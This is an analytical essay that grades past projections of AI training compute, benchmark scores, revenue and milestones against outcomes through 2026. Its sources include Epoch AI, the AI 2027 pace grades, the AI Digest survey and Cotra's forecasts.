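The first two factors were about right. Dean assumed the company would put 40% of its compute into training the new model for about eight months. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP works out to a share nearer 5%. Dean also expected experiments to take only about 4% to 5% of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

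Dean's supplement labels its sections on the world's stock of compute and on companies' shares as informed forecasts. It labels the section on how companies would use their compute, which is where the error came from, as "a best guess".

An outsider could also have doubted the first run at the time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said it "would be pretty irresponsible" to tie up about half the company's chips for three months, because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments.

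In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project left its prediction for the largest Chinese company's compute ungraded because it had too little data to estimate the outcome.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Training compute increased a hundredfold from each GPT generation to the next until GPT-5. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Epoch AI's explanation shows how a change in technique can make a projection of inputs wrong.

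Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training* it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in *post-training* it learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

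OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training at that scale needs many experiments and many specially made training problems, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. OpenAI instead chose a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as the company could manage.

OpenAI's total compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone who projected total compute from GPT-5's compute would have expected it to fall.

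The largest training runs were already no longer producing the best models. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the record for the largest run was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that growth would resume and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but its training compute is unknown. An Epoch AI overview that lists a dataset from September 2026 still names Grok 4 as the largest known run, though a larger one may well have taken place in secret. If Grok 4's run was the record in September 2026, extending growth of four to five times a year from GPT-4 gives a figure five to eleven times too high, a log error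 of +0.7 to +1.0.

A lack of chips would no longer explain the absence of a 10^27 FLOP training run. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. The site could complete such a run in about 50 days at a third of its peak speed.

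A single training run is also getting harder to define. Outsiders generally believe that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 continue the training of the same base model, so an auditor could count the shared pre-training once or three times. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, and the compute used to generate that data might belong in the total. A forecaster who projects the size of the largest run should state in advance how to count shared pre-training and data generation.

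### Keeping the three quantities consistent

Forecasters often extend the trends for training runs, company compute and world compute separately. This works only for a while, because the smaller quantities are growing faster, and a run can't use more compute than its company has or a company more than the world has. The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while OpenAI's total grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year.

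In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion.

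Forecasters who extend the average growth in the stock of AI computing capacity since 2022, which is 3.3-fold a year, are probably projecting too much. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions to the stock grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When additions grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth eventually slows towards the same rate.

### The scores

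The table gives the result for each projection, using the largest known run as a proxy for the largest run. "Confidence" refers to the outcome estimate, so a large error with low confidence may shrink if companies disclose more.

| Claim | Horizon | Outcome | Log error | Confidence in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended to July 2025 | 7 years | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | +3.0 to +4.7 | High enough, since no plausible secret run closes the gap |
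| Lohn and Musser: the trend breaks by about 2024 | 2–3 years | It broke | No number to score | High |
| Sevilla and colleagues: compute doubles every six months | 3½ years | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | −0.8 to −0.1 | Medium |
| Epoch AI: four to five times a year, to July 2025 | About 1 year | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.0 to +0.2 | Medium |
| The same, to September 2026 | About 2 years | No larger run known | +0.7 to +1.0 | Very low |
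| Cotra: a $1 billion run by 2025 | 5 years | About $500 million | +0.3 | Medium to low |
| Tournament's upper estimate: $70 million in 2025 | 3 years | About $500 million | −0.9 | Medium; secret runs would make the error larger |
| Dean: world stock of 18 million at the end of 2025 | 8 months | 16–20 million | −0.05 to +0.05 | Medium to high |
| Dean: leading company has 1.6 million in late 2025 | 8 months | About 1.7 million | −0.03 | Medium |
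| Dean: a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 | 10 months | No run above 5 × 10^26 known | +0.9 | Low |

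## Scoring projections of AI capabilities

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to score than forecasts of compute, because developers publish benchmark results with nearly every new model and outside groups repeat many of the tests. But most benchmarks stop being useful within two or three years, so no one can track progress on the same benchmark for long.

### Contests from before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. He asked how well the best AI would score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50%.

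Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 did much better. The best MATH score that year, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, fell at the 66th. The other forecasters' predictions were again too low.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked similar questions of more people. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, a mixture of superforecasters and specialists. They argued with one another in four stages, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, and stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four AI outcomes that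 occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the result is closer to one big surprise than to four. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the specialists, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

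The specialists forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but that may partly be because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. Climate specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, so the log error was +1.8 for the specialists and +1.5 for the superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

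Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. "No change" would have missed all four AI outcomes, so this result is a poor guide to the AI questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It probably beat "no change", though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

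### A survey about 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people where AI would stand a year later. The organizers kept 421 respondents after filtering the data. These respondents were not typical, and Epoch AI reports that the site recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

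The skill scores below compare the median answer with "no change". Figures in brackets use a later or corrected starting value.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 (0.96) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 (0.94) |
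| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 (0.23) |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion ($6.4 billion) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 (0.40) |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

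The score for SWE-bench falls from 0.73 to 0.23 because the simple rule's error shrinks, while the forecast's error stays at 7.1 points. Copying the old score of 55% would have missed by 25.9 points, but copying the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model would have missed by only 9.2. FrontierMath's starting score rose even more, from 2% to 24%, but its skill score hardly changed because the median forecast was so close to the outcome.

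Neither starting score is right for everybody, because o3 was announced while the survey was open. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) gives the survey dates as 30 November to 20 January. Of the 413 people in the rankings that AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* quotes, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The best solution is to calculate a separate median for each group and compare it with the score that group could have known. Even that isn't perfect, since the survey page kept showing the old scores for several weeks.

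Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which lowers the skill score from 0.85 to 0.74. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, so untested models might have scored higher.

On Cybench, some respondents expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Others ignored the existing trend and based their forecasts on how hard the tasks sounded.

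Revenue was the largest underestimate, with a log error of −0.28. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an August figure for OpenAI instead of a December one. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have given $21.8 billion from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains nearly half of the log error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

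Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. These three estimates score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three linked questions are too few to establish much, and OpenAI controlled the outcomes and deleted a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

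### The pace of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* gave numbers for many dates, and the group has graded them with a measure of its own. In effect:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

A pace of 1 means events are happening as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. For instance, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion in June, and it was worth that much by October. Counting from publication, the increase took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

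In February 2026 AI Futures Project put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged the predictions' scores within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Without grouping by category, the 15 scores have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged 53%.

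The group prefers the lower figure because, it argues, the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI. That reason is sensible, and the lower figure makes the group's own record look worse. But forecasters should fix the weights, like any other choice of measure, when they publish the forecast.

An error in a graph affected the grade for coding even more. The best 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times in five, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of an incorrectly drawn path in a graph the group had shared.

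One outcome can get two grades. Suppose the measurement came ten months after publication. A pace of 1.04 means that the model's path reached the measured time horizon after 10.4 months, while the path on the graph reached it after 6.6. An auditor should report both grades, one to test the model and the other to test what readers saw.

AI's boost to software research received the lowest grade, about 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland's group explained that this mostly reflected a change in its estimate of the starting point. A METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, so the group lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then roughly the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Much of the grade therefore depends on the starting estimate, as it does for SWE-bench and revenue.

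In the AI 2027 scenario, SWE-bench scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions were about one month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of that rise may reflect faster progress, but the new total leaves out the poor SWE-bench result, so the two totals aren't quite comparable.

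Three months later, the lowest grade reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, they had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive of their forecasts.

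That looks like a serious miss, although the outcome is itself uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI's share is the same across that range, the speed-up from AI is between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold.

The time horizon has probably fallen behind the forecast. On a central path from the old model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November the best AI models could handle tasks of about one working week, but only at the easier 50% standard, so the prediction is likely to be at least three times too high. This was hard to foresee from the February grade of 1.04, because the old model assumed that each doubling would come faster than the last, and such a curve looks much like steady growth in its first year.

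### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, although by her own account she "completely bombed" the revenue question. She overestimated almost every benchmark. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, with a range for most of the numbers.

At the time, the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given slightly under 20 hours.

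The forecast looked too low within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100. Taking a working week as 40 hours, METR's November result gives these errors:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Log error against 40 hours |
|---|---|
| No change | −0.92 |
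| Long-run trend, about 20 hours | −0.30 |
| Cotra in January, 24 hours | −0.22 |
| Cotra in March, 100 hours | +0.40 |

The January forecast beat both simple rules, with a skill score (computed in logs) of 0.76 against "no change" and 0.26 against the trend. So far, the March revision has overshot. METR's figure could still rise before January. At its latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would go from 40 hours in late November to about 52 by the end of December, and the January and March forecasts would then be about equally far off. METR has also changed its tasks since, so all these comparisons are rough.

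On Cotra's second measure, Epoch AI's capabilities index, progress by mid-August was, by contrast, about on schedule or a little behind. She expected the index to climb from 154 to 169 over the year. A straight line between those points gives 163 for mid-August, when the AI Futures Project was using 161. Epoch AI changed its method in November, which will complicate scoring the forecast at the end of the year.

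She also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence had them like this:

| | Met or probably met | Unclear | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks at 80% | Playing a Pokémon game; the hardest Olympiad problem; a simple visual novel | A child's birthday party | A four-minute video |
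| Five tasks at 20% | – | A publishable mathematics paper | A wedding; a festival-quality film; a long, high-quality game; expert play in a new card game |

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. A count suggests a smaller lead. Her probabilities add up to five tasks by the end of December. With 60% of the period gone, an even pace would have produced three. AI had probably completed three, or four if the mathematics paper counts, which is between 0% and 33% ahead of that pace. The count is crude because milestones may not arrive evenly. Mathematics was much further ahead than the table can show. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions.

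She warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A forecaster can also be right about average progress but badly wrong about a particular kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long.

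The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a larger group made in the spring. The median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record on 20 April was 1.5 hours. METR had already published a doubling time of 131 days for the 50% time horizon, and at that rate the 80% record would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of December. All three groups were forecasting a marked slowdown, as the IEA had done for solar. The final figures aren't in, but the 50% horizon is now about a working week, so the medians look low.

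### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The forecast rests on effective compute growing about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about half an order of magnitude. Scott Alexander used an estimate of 10.7-fold when reviewing Bio Anchors, so this part of the essay has held up well. Nathan Delisle's review after one year also found the trend roughly supported, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude off it.

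By mid-2026, AI investment had exceeded the projections in Aschenbrenner's essay, but revenue had fallen short of them. He had sketched revenue of about $100 billion a year, while the highest figure in Jamie Harris's March 2026 review was around $60 billion, a log error of +0.22. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue, so it isn't safe to assume that forecasts of AI revenue will err in either direction.

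Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was on open models. He expected them to fade as the leading American companies guarded their algorithms, but they have stayed within months of the best closed models. The very best models have remained closed, and a defender could say he meant only that. But the essay's case for guarding model weights as national secrets depends on open models falling further behind, because secrecy gives only a short lead if rivals can download a comparable model a few months later.

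The essay's predictions of human-level AI by 2027 and a government project to build it are still unresolved. Its later claims, about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, are the ones most people read it for, but they can't be scored yet.

### Which way the errors ran

| Forecasts, by date | Capabilities | Money and public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Far too low | – |
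| Tournament, 2022 | Too low | – |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Effective compute about right | Investment too low, revenue too high |
| Cotra, December 2024 | Mostly too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| AI Digest survey, end of 2024 | Two close, two too low, one too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Too high in 2025, mixed in 2026 | Revenue slightly too low, valuation too high |
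| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon too low, index about right | Not yet known |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Probably too low | – |

Forecasts were clearly too low in 2021 and 2022, but the direction of the error has varied since then. Raising every forecast to correct for the tournament's errors would have made Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 worse. Lowering forecasts in response to her 2025 results would then have made her time-horizon forecast for 2026 worse. Kaack and colleagues found much the same when they tried to correct the EIA's projections for past bias.

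Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own extrapolations from March 2025 were too low.

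His conclusion fits 2026 better than 2025. If he had ended his assessment in February, when *AI 2027* was at 65% and SWE-bench scores had fallen short of nearly everyone's forecasts, "almost everyone underestimated it" would have been much harder to defend. The table's eight rows are also not independent tests, because one surprise, the arrival of models trained to reason, affected every forecast about 2025, and the acceleration of 2026 affected every forecast about this year.

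### When a benchmark runs out

Percentage points also become misleading near the top of a scale. The survey's median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench and 20 too low on Cybench, so the Cybench error looks almost three times as large. The two errors are closer in size when compared as ratios of failure rates. Respondents expected AI to fail 12% of SWE-bench tasks, and it failed 19.1%, or 1.6 times as many. On Cybench they expected it to fail 38%, and it failed 18%, or fewer than half as many. In base-10 logs, the errors are 0.20 and 0.32.

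Eventually the test becomes useless for telling good forecasts from bad ones. Epoch AI found that at least one of the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved each of 87% of the problems, and it thinks 5% to 10% of the problems may be faulty. Someone who expected modest further progress would therefore forecast a score of about 90%, as would someone who expected a revolution.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from around 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, and Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in between. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected scores on the original three tiers to reach about 80% by the end of 2026. So FrontierMath, the best-predicted item in the 2025 survey, is unlikely to supply a long record, whereas the EIA's 2022 tables cover 29 years of outcomes for total energy consumption.

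Time horizons avoid this problem only if METR can keep finding or building longer tasks. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, its suite had only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains Cotra's whole range for the end of the year, 15 to 40 hours.

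### From benchmarks to larger claims

People mostly want to know about bigger things than test scores, such as jobs, profits, and when AI will match human experts. So far there's little sign that a good record of forecasting benchmark scores makes someone's views on these more credible.

The most direct test of this came from the tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with the risks of catastrophe they expected by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Three members of the AI Futures Project, who expect very fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st. These results are impressive, but the project reported only staff who had agreed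 to share their names.

These tests are weak. The survey had hundreds of respondents but only five benchmarks, all about the same year, so a real link between short-range skill and long-range judgement could easily go undetected. The lack of a correlation in the tournament shows only that the accurate forecasters didn't lean towards one side on catastrophe. Their views could still be right.

Scoring benchmark forecasts may do little to settle when AI will match people. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about that date, and a crucial part of their disagreement is how much we can learn about real work from benchmarks. Two people could make identical benchmark forecasts that prove exactly right and still disagree just as much about the date.

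METR built RE-Bench to measure the automation of AI research, and the median respondent predicted its 2025 result almost perfectly. The best AI beat the strong human solution, but companies still needed their researchers. The benchmark consists of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves huge codebases, many jobs at once and choices about what is worth trying.

METR's November tests looked at some of those choices. Models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but the choice of a research direction is harder to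 check this way.

Practical effects don't always lag behind benchmark scores. Revenue in 2025 grew much faster than the survey's respondents expected, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI and got the benchmarks roughly right. And if METR's estimate for Anthropic is close, AI was already speeding up AI research considerably in the same month that it failed those tests of judgement. A track record on economic effects or automated research requires forecasting those quantities directly, and they are harder to measure than benchmark scores. Even for revenue, which seems simple to measure, the question's starting figure was about a quarter too low.
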